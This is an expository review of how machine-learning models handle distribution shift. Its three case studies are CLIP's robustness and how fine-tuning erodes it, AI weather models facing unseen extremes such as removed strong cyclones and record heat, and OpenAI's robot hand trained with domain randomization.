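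CLIP was trained on more images than earlier models, with captions instead of class labels, a different training objective and a different mix of pictures. Fang and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, partly by using ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text so that a model can learn from captions while the pictures stay the same. None of the captions, the training objective or the number of images explained CLIP's large gain in robustness. Switching from ImageNet photographs to YFCC, a broader collection of online photographs, changed robustness substantially. They concluded that the choice of training images matters most, and that captions help mainly by making a varied collection easy to assemble.

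*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes a rival finding by other researchers that models trained with captions are more robust than models trained on images alone if the data set is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent. It treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as unsettled. Fang and colleagues have more direct evidence about CLIP's large gain over ImageNet models, but their result does not rule out a smaller contribution from good captions.

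CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness when it was adapted to ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled photographs to fit a new final layer on top of CLIP's features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. A model adapted with only 16 labelled examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

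### How fine-tuning erodes the gain

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model in one of two ways. In *linear probing* they freeze the features and train only the last layer (the head), while in *full fine-tuning* they train every layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts, starting from CLIP and another well-pretrained model. The shifts included going from photographs to sketches and from satellite images of some regions to images of others.

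| Method | Average accuracy on familiar images | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

Fine-tuning gained 2 points on familiar images and lost 7 on shifted ones. A model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is always $2(x_1 + x_2)$, and the pretrained feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The feature is already right apart from its scale, and the head multiplies it by $v$, which starts at 1. All the new training examples have $x_2 = 0$.

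Linear probing changes only $v$. It finds $v = 2$, which fits the training examples and is also right for every other input. Fine-tuning changes $b_1$ along with $v$. The two start equal and receive equal updates, so they grow together until their product is 2, when each is about 1.41. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because training examples with $x_2 = 0$ give no reason to change it. The fine-tuned model computes

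$$1.41\,(1.41\,x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1 + 1.41\,x_2.$$

The fine-tuned model makes no errors on the training examples, but for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 1.41 instead of 2. Fine-tuning changed the feature in the direction that the training data covered and not in the other, so a single head no longer works for both.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. They found the same pattern in real networks, where the features of familiar images changed more than those of shifted images. Stopping early does not solve the problem. Their remedy was to do linear probing first and then fine-tune. In the example, probing sets $v$ to 2, which brings the training error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In the experiments, the two-step method was 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on shifted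 ones.

The argument depends on the pretrained features already suiting the shifted images, for instance because pretraining included similar pictures. With a weaker pretrained model or a very small shift, ordinary fine-tuning could do better than linear probing. Protecting good features preserves what the model learned in pretraining but cannot add features it never learned. Distortion also explains only part of the loss of robustness, since CLIP lost most of its effective robustness even when its features were frozen and only the final layer was new.

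Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed another remedy, which takes place after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned one, they use the blend

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense. Here the second network started from the first, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight path between them. The blend can therefore combine the zero-shot model's strength on shifted images with much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on familiar ones.

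Researchers have since applied weight averaging to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the original result as an improvement on shifted data with no loss on familiar data. Its experiments blend early and late versions of language models that were learning to solve problems step by step. Early versions give more varied answers, while later ones are more often right on the first try. The blend kept both advantages and was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. However, giving varied answers to mathematics problems is different from being robust to new conditions.

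*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme loss during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately harmful changes. One version of CLIP, trained this way to tell car models apart, then recognised only 2.8% of unaltered pictures. When the researchers began with unaltered pictures and increased the changes gradually, it recognised 90.9%. As with linear probing before fine-tuning, the order of training affected how much the model kept from pretraining.

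### Copying attention alone

Two studies from 2026 examine which part of a pretrained network provides the benefit. Both concern vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called *attention* to control how much information each patch takes from the others. Work from 2024 had suggested that attention was nearly all that mattered, and that a new network could copy only the attention patterns of a pretrained "teacher", learn everything else from scratch, and still get the full benefit of the teacher's weights.

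Whether copying a teacher's attention helped depended on the teacher. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 teachers from 11 model families. Copying attention helped with seven families and hurt with four, including CLIP. In the worst case, accuracy was 5.1 points below that of a network trained from scratch. They then tested two of the successful families and two of the failing ones on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The successful families raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.4 points, and the failing ones lowered it by 2.4 to 3.7.

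The loss occurred because the new networks lacked small components that the failing teachers had, such as an extra normalisation step in CLIP. Adding these components, with random weights, turned the loss into a gain for all four families. The attention patterns are therefore useful only in a network with a compatible design.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, studied the related finding that networks with copied attention are less robust than fine-tuned ones. In his experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, the new network copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly, coming 97 times closer to it than a fine-tuned network did. He measured robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on familiar data, not as distance above a line. The difference in robustness appeared at first, but after full training it shrank below his preset threshold in two of three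 runs. Forcing the attention patterns to change had no detectable effect on robustness. This suggests that the remaining difference comes from the features rather than the attention patterns, which fits Kumar and colleagues' account. However, the experiments used one small type of network and three runs per condition, so they are weak evidence about large models.

### Whether the test images are still new

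A shifted test set measures robustness only if the shift is new to the model. Sketches are unusual for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP, which was trained on 400 million internet images, has probably seen many. Radford and colleagues looked for near-copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 test collections, the median share of overlapping images was 2.2%, and the overlap raised overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. They could not check how many copies their detector had missed.

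*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests whether CLIP's performance depends on training images that resemble the test images, including those that are not near-copies. Researchers removed training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's pictures are, and trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), however, attributes CLIP's robustness under natural shifts at least partly to overlap between training and test data, and reports that CLIP is not robust to artificial changes or adversarial attacks.

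The removal experiment is the stronger evidence on close matches because it changed the training data and measured the result. It shows that CLIP does not depend on close matches. But removing the sketches most like those in a test set may leave other sketches in the training data, so the experiment cannot show how CLIP would handle a kind of picture that was missing from that data.

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. CLIP read 88% of the digits correctly, which was worse than a simple statistical model working directly from the pixels. On unusual tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, its accuracy could be close to that of guessing. They wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on the assumption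 that its training data is varied enough to leave nothing unfamiliar, which they called naive.

They also compared CLIP with five people who had to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. With no examples, the people got 54% right and CLIP got 93.5%. After seeing one picture of each breed, the people got 76% right, and nearly all the improvement was on pictures where they had first answered "I don't know". CLIP could not give that answer because, like Dietterich's insect classifier, it has to give every picture one of the names on its list.

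## Weather and climate models that learn from simulations and meet unseen extremes

Weather is a good field for separating transfer from extrapolation, in which a model must go beyond all its experience. Every weather observation has a date and a place, so researchers can delete one kind of event from the training data and then test a model on that kind. This is harder with CLIP, because nobody can be sure which kinds of picture its training data lacked. Meteorologists also have simulators based on physics.

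### Learning El Niño from simulated climates

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and affects weather around the world. Forecasters track it with the Niño3.4 index, which measures how much warmer or cooler than normal the sea surface is in part of the equatorial Pacific. Ham, Kim and Luo (2019), in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, trained a small image network to predict this index up to 23 months ahead. The network's inputs are maps of ocean temperature, at the surface and averaged over the top 300 metres, for three consecutive months.

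The real record was too short to train such a network. Global ocean temperature data begin in 1871, which left fewer than 150 examples for each calendar month. The researchers therefore trained the network first on CMIP5, an international collection of climate simulations, which raised the number of examples to nearly 3,000 per month, according to the science magazine Eos. They then fine-tuned it on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past conditions that combines observations with a physical model, for the years 1871 to 1973. They tested it on the years 1984 to 2017, leaving a ten-year gap because the ocean changes slowly and the last training years might otherwise have contained information about the first test years.

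The correlation between the forecasts and the real index stayed above 0.5 up to 17 months ahead. At 17 months, SINTEX-F, a leading physics-based system, reached 0.37. The network beat every physics-based system in the comparison at lead times over six months. Ham and colleagues credit the improvement partly to the amount of simulated data and partly to the two-stage training.

The network could have learned errors from the simulations. If the climate models consistently put a warning sign in the wrong part of the ocean, for example, the network would have learned the wrong location. Ham and colleagues write that fine-tuning corrected the systematic errors, though Ham told Eos that they did not fully understand why. The test results suggest that any remaining errors did little harm between 1984 and 2017. But fine-tuning can correct only what the real record covers, and this record, from 1871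 to 1973, had about 100 examples per calendar month. A bias about a kind of event that did not occur in those years would probably have survived.

Some El Niños warm mainly the eastern Pacific and others the central Pacific, but all those in the historical training period were of one type. Ham and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on simulations alone to predict whether an El Niño would be eastern, central or mixed. Forecasting 12 months ahead, it was right 66.7% of the time. Random guessing would score between 12.5% and 62.5% in 95% of cases, so the network did better than chance, but not by much. None of the physics-based systems did significantly better than chance. This is modest evidence that simulated experience can replace missing real experience, but it does not show that the network can extrapolate, because the simulations contained the types it had to recognise.

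### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. The researchers created gray swans by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns entirely from data and contains no physical equations. FourCastNet takes 20 variables that describe the global atmosphere, predicts their values six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead.

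The data came from ERA5, a reanalysis of global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The air pressure at the centre of a cyclone indicates its strength, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Sun and colleagues made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
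| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa threshold roughly corresponds to storms of Category 3 and above. The random set controlled for the loss of data. The researchers trained five models on each set, each from different random weights, for a total of 25. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, and treated these storms as Category 5.

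One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023. The models trained on the full and random sets predicted this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts went below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen again. Their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have meant a moderate Category 3 storm.

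The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening on the first day. The strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm had passed the threshold, they predicted that it would weaken toward the range in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

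Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because these models matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Their forecasts gave no sign of error either, so a forecaster using them would have seen a confident prediction of a much milder storm.

### Borrowing storms from another ocean

The models did much better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and models trained without strong North Atlantic storms did the same in the Atlantic. Many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of models trained on the full dataset.

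Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain information about location. The models could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain oceans, but they applied what they had learned about them to other oceans. On average they still did worse than the models trained on all the data, possibly because their training data included fewer strong storms. About 51% of the samples removed to create the set without strong cyclones came from the Western Pacific, and only about 9% came from the North Atlantic.

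The models transferred what they had learned only between storms of the same kind. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from moist rising air that releases heat as its water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. The relationship between wind and pressure also differs between the two.

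Sun and colleagues also checked whether FourCastNet had learned the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the circling wind:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ is the speed of the balanced wind around it, $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this equation, but within about 200 km of the centre, those predicted by FourCastNet did not, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The fully trained models predicted strong storms fairly well without reproducing one of the main laws governing them. They seem to have relied on examples of strong storms, which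 would explain why FourCastNet could apply those examples to another ocean but could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

The experiment covered one kind of extreme and one AI model, which the researchers chose partly because training it took little compute. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test this. Meteorologists also know about Category 5 cyclones, so the models failed on an event that was missing from their data but known to their designers.

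### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

New records can test a model on unseen extremes without deleting anything from its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather at a point on land broke the local record for that calendar month in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring points.

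They compared several AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast, HRES. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and generally underestimated how extreme the actual records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had much less of this bias.

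Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested are trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 40°C and the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. A perfectly trained model would forecast 39°C, and so would not predict a record despite the 50% chance of one.

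This explains why such models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES was closer on days when records occurred. In the example, the average forecast is 3 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 42°C. On those days, a single simulation drawn from the same two possibilities would be exactly right half the time and 6 degrees too low the other half, which is also 3 degrees too low on average. HRES must therefore have had better information about those days or a tendency to run hot. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with one version of GraphCast on cases in which both had *forecast* a record. That selection should penalise a model that runs hot, but HRES was still better. Some of the AI models' shortfall may therefore have come from poorer forecasting rather than from averaging.

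Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts, as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble does. They tested forecasts of heat on land in 2022 using the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Three days ahead, the AI models WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen scored 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16% but improved its Brier score by only 14%.

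The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases for 2022, and the ECMWF analysis that Wessel and colleagues mainly used contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records in some comparisons. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again outperformed the ensemble, with Brier scores for records 7–19% better at lead times of three to three and a half days.

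Other work also favours the AI models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores single forecasts by the information they contain, not by their raw values, and finds that the relative skill of the two kinds of model hardly changes for extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that, for 178 tropical cyclones, two operational AI models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near the cyclones than over the whole globe.

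These results are compatible with the removed-cyclone experiment. When London broke its temperature record in July 2022, the AI models had given the observed temperature a substantial probability, while every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. A record for London in July would be an ordinary temperature in many hotter places, so a model can have seen similar heat elsewhere. Forecasting it is closer to forecasting storms in one ocean after training on similar storms in another than to forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data. Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They tested only heat extremes in a single year, so the results may not hold for extreme rain or wind.

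### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

If AI weather models need examples of extremes, developers could simulate them, as some do with rare traffic events for self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues recommend this because physics-based climate models can generate large numbers of plausible extremes that have never happened. They say the approach has already shown promise, citing FourCastNet's better forecasts when its training data included strong cyclones. But those cyclones came from the historical reanalysis, so the example doesn't test whether simulated extremes would help as much.

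Sun and colleagues considered several sources of artificial storms, since giving rare examples more weight in training cannot help when there are none. Generative AI could produce new storms, but it may have the same limits as the forecasting models. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still calls it an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than those in their training data. Sun and colleagues thought physics-based simulations were more promising, though developers would have to fit an artificial storm into a realistic global atmosphere without causing unphysical forecasts.

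Extremes are rare in simulations too, so waiting for them to occur wastes a lot of computing. In *rare-event sampling*, researchers run many copies of a simulation, stop those that are not heading toward an extreme, and make slightly altered copies of those that are. A fast AI model can help guess which runs to keep. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines such an AI model with a physics-based climate model.

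Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm instead. They choose an outcome and use a weather model to calculate which small changes to the starting conditions would push the simulation toward it. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. With such changes, the simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal list training data for AI models among the method's possible uses.

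Sun and colleagues suggested, but did not try, adding simulated strong storms to the training set from which they had removed the real ones. This would directly test whether FourCastNet could then predict real Category 5 cyclones. The El Niño results give some reason for optimism, since a network trained only on simulations could identify types of event that its historical record lacked. Even if the method works for cyclones, it can prepare a model only for extremes that the simulator can produce.

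## OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, first to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The researchers knew their simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. They improved it where they could, but relied mainly on domain randomization, which meant training on a huge number of randomly altered versions of the simulator. This method had already worked on simpler problems.

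### Earlier work with noisy simulators

In the 1990s, some researchers designed robot controllers by simulated evolution, in which a computer tests many candidates and creates new ones from the best. The search could exploit errors in the simulator. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed masking the badly modelled parts with noise. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), his rule was to vary completely at random everything in the simulator that has no basis in reality, and to vary slightly everything that does. A controller that succeeds under these conditions cannot depend on features that exist only in the simulator. One set of Jakobi's controllers distinguished a triangle from a square and steered a real robot toward the triangle in very noisy conditions. But he gave no general method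 for choosing what to vary and by how much.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks to locate objects on a table using crude computer-generated images with random colours, patterns, lights, camera positions and distracting objects. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world might look to the network like one more variation. The networks' average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam images of eight simple shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so some of the gap between simulated and real images remained.

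In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained one version of their vision system without randomization. Its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, about as bad as guessing at random. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

### Turning a block

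*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the first project, which used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a series of given orientations. The simulator treated soft contacts as rigid and applied force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons. The researchers did not use the pressure sensors in the fingertips, because they could not simulate the readings well. Motion capture tracked the fingertips, and either motion capture or three cameras tracked the block.

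The researchers randomized the simulator's physics at the start of each practice run, or *episode*. They multiplied the block's dimensions by a number between 0.95 and 1.05, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and masses by 0.5 to 1.5. They also varied gravity, the damping of the joints and the strength of the motors. These values stayed fixed throughout the episode, while the simulator added noise to the observations, delayed the policy's actions, and pushed the block with small random forces to stand in for effects it did not model.

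The policy did not receive the values drawn. It earned a reward for turning the block toward the target, with 5 extra points for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. Reinforcement learning then searched for the policy with the highest average return over all the draws:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left[J_\lambda(\pi)\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the list of physical values, $P$ is the distribution the simulator draws them from, and $J_\lambda(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return when the simulator uses those values.

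The researchers counted how many targets the hand reached in a row before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50. In ten trials on the real hand, the median was 13 for the policy trained with full randomization and 0 for the one trained with none. Leaving out only the physics variation, or only the extra effects such as delays and random pushes, lowered the median to 2. The fully randomized policy still did much better in simulation, where its median was 50.

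One reason to expect any transfer is that the real hand may match some value of $\lambda$ inside the range. Even then, a policy that does well on average across the range may do badly in reality. Suppose there are 100 equally likely simulators, one of them identical to reality, and the policy falls short of the best possible return by an average of 1 point. The whole shortfall could come from the simulator that matches reality, and the policy would then fall 100 points short on the real hand.

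The real hand also had features that no value of $\lambda$ could produce. A policy that works in many different simulators cannot depend on the details of any one of them, so it may tolerate some effects that none of them contains. But it can still depend on whatever they all have in common. None of OpenAI's simulators included the screw holes in the real hand, where the edge of the object sometimes got stuck. With a ball, the hand achieved only a few rotations in a row. The researchers suspected that this was because rolling objects were more sensitive to the screw holes, or because they had not varied any of the simulator's settings for rolling.

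### Letting the ranges grow

By 2019 the researchers had changed the hand and the simulator. When they ran the 2018 policy again, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. They trained a new policy with the old randomization ranges, and it averaged 42.5 rotations in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. The ranges had worked in 2018 partly because people had spent months tuning them to that hardware.

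Akkaya and colleagues replaced this tuning with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot, so its range has no width.
2. In about half of the episodes, the algorithm picks one parameter and fixes it at the upper or lower end of its range. It draws all the others at random from their own ranges.
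3. It records how many goals the policy reaches. After 240 results for the same end of the same range, it takes their average.
4. If the average is 20 or more, that end moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward by 0.02. Otherwise it stays where it is.
5. In the remaining episodes, every parameter is random, and the policy simply trains.

The simulator computes the size of the cube, for example, as $5.7\,e^{0.15\lambda}$ cm, where $\lambda$ is now the single number that controls size. Suppose the upper end of the range is at $\lambda = 0.50$, or 6.14 cm. If the policy averages 23 successes per episode over 240 episodes with a cube of that size, the upper end moves to 0.52, or 6.16 cm. If the next 240 episodes average 14, it stays there. If a later average is 8, it moves back to 0.50. By the end of training, the range ran from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, or roughly from $\lambda =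 -1$ to $\lambda = 1$. Moving just the upper end of this one range from 0 to 1 takes at least 50 moves, and therefore at least 12,000 test episodes.

ADR ended up with much wider ranges than people had chosen. For the block task:

| Property | Range set by hand, 2018 | Range after ADR, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block, relative to average | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| Mass of the block, relative to average | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
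| Gravity | mostly 9.0 to 10.6 m/s² | 6.0 to 14.0 m/s² |

Gravity in the laboratory is constant, but varying it in simulation forced the policy to adapt instead of memorising one solution. After the same training time, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 rotations on the real hand and the policy with manually set ranges averaged 2.7, although their scores in simulation were nearly equal. With much longer training, the ADR average reached 32.0. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but wider ranges were associated with better results at every stage.

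ADR adjusts how far each parameter varies, but only for parameters that people have chosen. Akkaya and colleagues wrote that ADR cannot randomize an effect that the simulator does not model. As a partial remedy, they used small neural networks with random weights to interfere with the hand's movements and push on the cube. In simulation, this worked better than training an opponent to interfere as harmfully as possible, which suggested to them that variety matters more for transfer than difficulty.

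### What memory adds

Both projects used a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information forward from earlier observations. Suppose a cube is equally likely to be slippery or sticky, and looks the same either way. A firm grip turns the slippery cube, a light grip turns the sticky one, and the wrong grip does nothing. A policy without memory wastes an average of 500 out of 1,000 attempts, whatever it does. A policy with memory can try a firm grip, detect whether the cube turns, and use the right grip from then on, so it wastes at most one attempt.

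In the block experiments, the policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, and two versions without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5. The researchers ran these trials at different times, so the state of the hand may have differed. In a simulator without randomization, memory made no difference. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its internal state contained enough information to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

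Akkaya and colleagues found the same for the Rubik's Cube. Predictions of the cube's size became more than 80% accurate, but predictions of its mass were only 50–60% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. They suggested that the policy kept only the information it needed, since mass matters less when the hand flips a cube slowly.

The researchers also wiped the policy's memory in the middle of simulated trials. The next flip took longer, and later flips sped up again. The first flip of a trial took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which eventually settled at 4 seconds. The slowdown after a memory wipe was much smaller, so part of the delay at the start of a trial came from awkward starting positions.

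The internal state therefore works somewhat like the belief $b_t$ in the mathematical description of robots. It uses recent experience to narrow down the current physics, although nobody programmed it to do so. Size and mass are known unknowns, because they were already parameters of the simulator.

### When randomization alone is enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved conditions under which this approach works without any real-world training. They treat the simulator as a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible worlds. One of these, $M^*$, is the real one, but the agent does not know which. Training finds the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return over $\mathcal{U}$, and the policy may base each action on everything that has happened so far. Its shortfall in the real world is

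$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{M^*} - V^{\pi}_{M^*},$$

the return of the best policy for the real world minus the return of $\pi$ there. (This is a different quantity from the performance gap.)

If the task lasts $H$ steps, the worst possible shortfall is proportional to $H$. If $\mathcal{U}$ is finite and any two of its worlds differ clearly for at least one state and action, the shortfall grows no faster than $(\log H)^3$. Without that clear difference, or with infinitely many worlds that vary smoothly enough, it grows at most roughly as $\sqrt{H}$. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 then multiplies the possible reward by 100 but the limit on the shortfall by only about 10. The loss per step shrinks because the policy uses early steps to find out which world it is in and later steps to act on what it has learned.

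The proof makes several demanding assumptions:

- The real world is one of the simulated worlds.
- The agent observes the state fully.
- Training finds the best possible policy with memory.
- In every world, the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time.

Chen and colleagues showed that without the last assumption the shortfall can be proportional to $H$, which makes the guarantee useless. In the example of the two grips, this happens if the wrong grip drops the cube, because by the time the mistake shows which kind of cube it was, it is too late to correct it.

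OpenAI's hand met none of these assumptions exactly. It could not pick up a cube it had dropped, its observations were noisy, and the real hand was not in the set of simulators. The theorem therefore helps explain why randomization and memory work well together, but it does not guarantee that the hand will succeed. It also does not cover unknown unknowns, because its assumptions exclude them.

### The Rubik's Cube results

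A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because its faces turn and can jam. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The researchers trained the network on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, gathered over several months while they kept changing the simulator and the network.

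OpenAI tested the hand by giving it a solved cube to scramble in a fixed sequence, which is as hard as solving the cube from the scrambled position. The full sequence had 43 steps (26 quarter turns and 17 flips). OpenAI also recorded how often the hand completed half the sequence, or 22 steps. Cameras tracked the cube's position in every trial. In most trials, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces, but in one set of trials the cameras measured the angles too.

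| Training | Typical width of ranges | Source of face angles | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | at most 0.57 | sensors in cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 0.92 | sensors in cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | 1.60 | sensors in cube | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months (best policy) | 1.61 | sensors in cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same best policy | 1.61 | cameras | 20% | 0% |

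The widths are on ADR's own scale and come from the published average of their logarithms. Each row again covers ten trials, so 20% means two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. A third trial ended one step short of the full scramble. If every step were equally likely to fail, the hand would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to complete all 43 in 20% of trials. The hand was therefore fairly reliable at each step, but a single failure ended the trial, so it usually didn't complete the full sequence.

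### A glove, tied fingers and a stuffed giraffe

The researchers also disturbed the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a stuffed giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips in every condition. OpenAI called the system "adaptable enough to handle unexpected situations not seen during training" in a tweet reproduced by the newsletter Normcore Tech, and gave the giraffe as an example.

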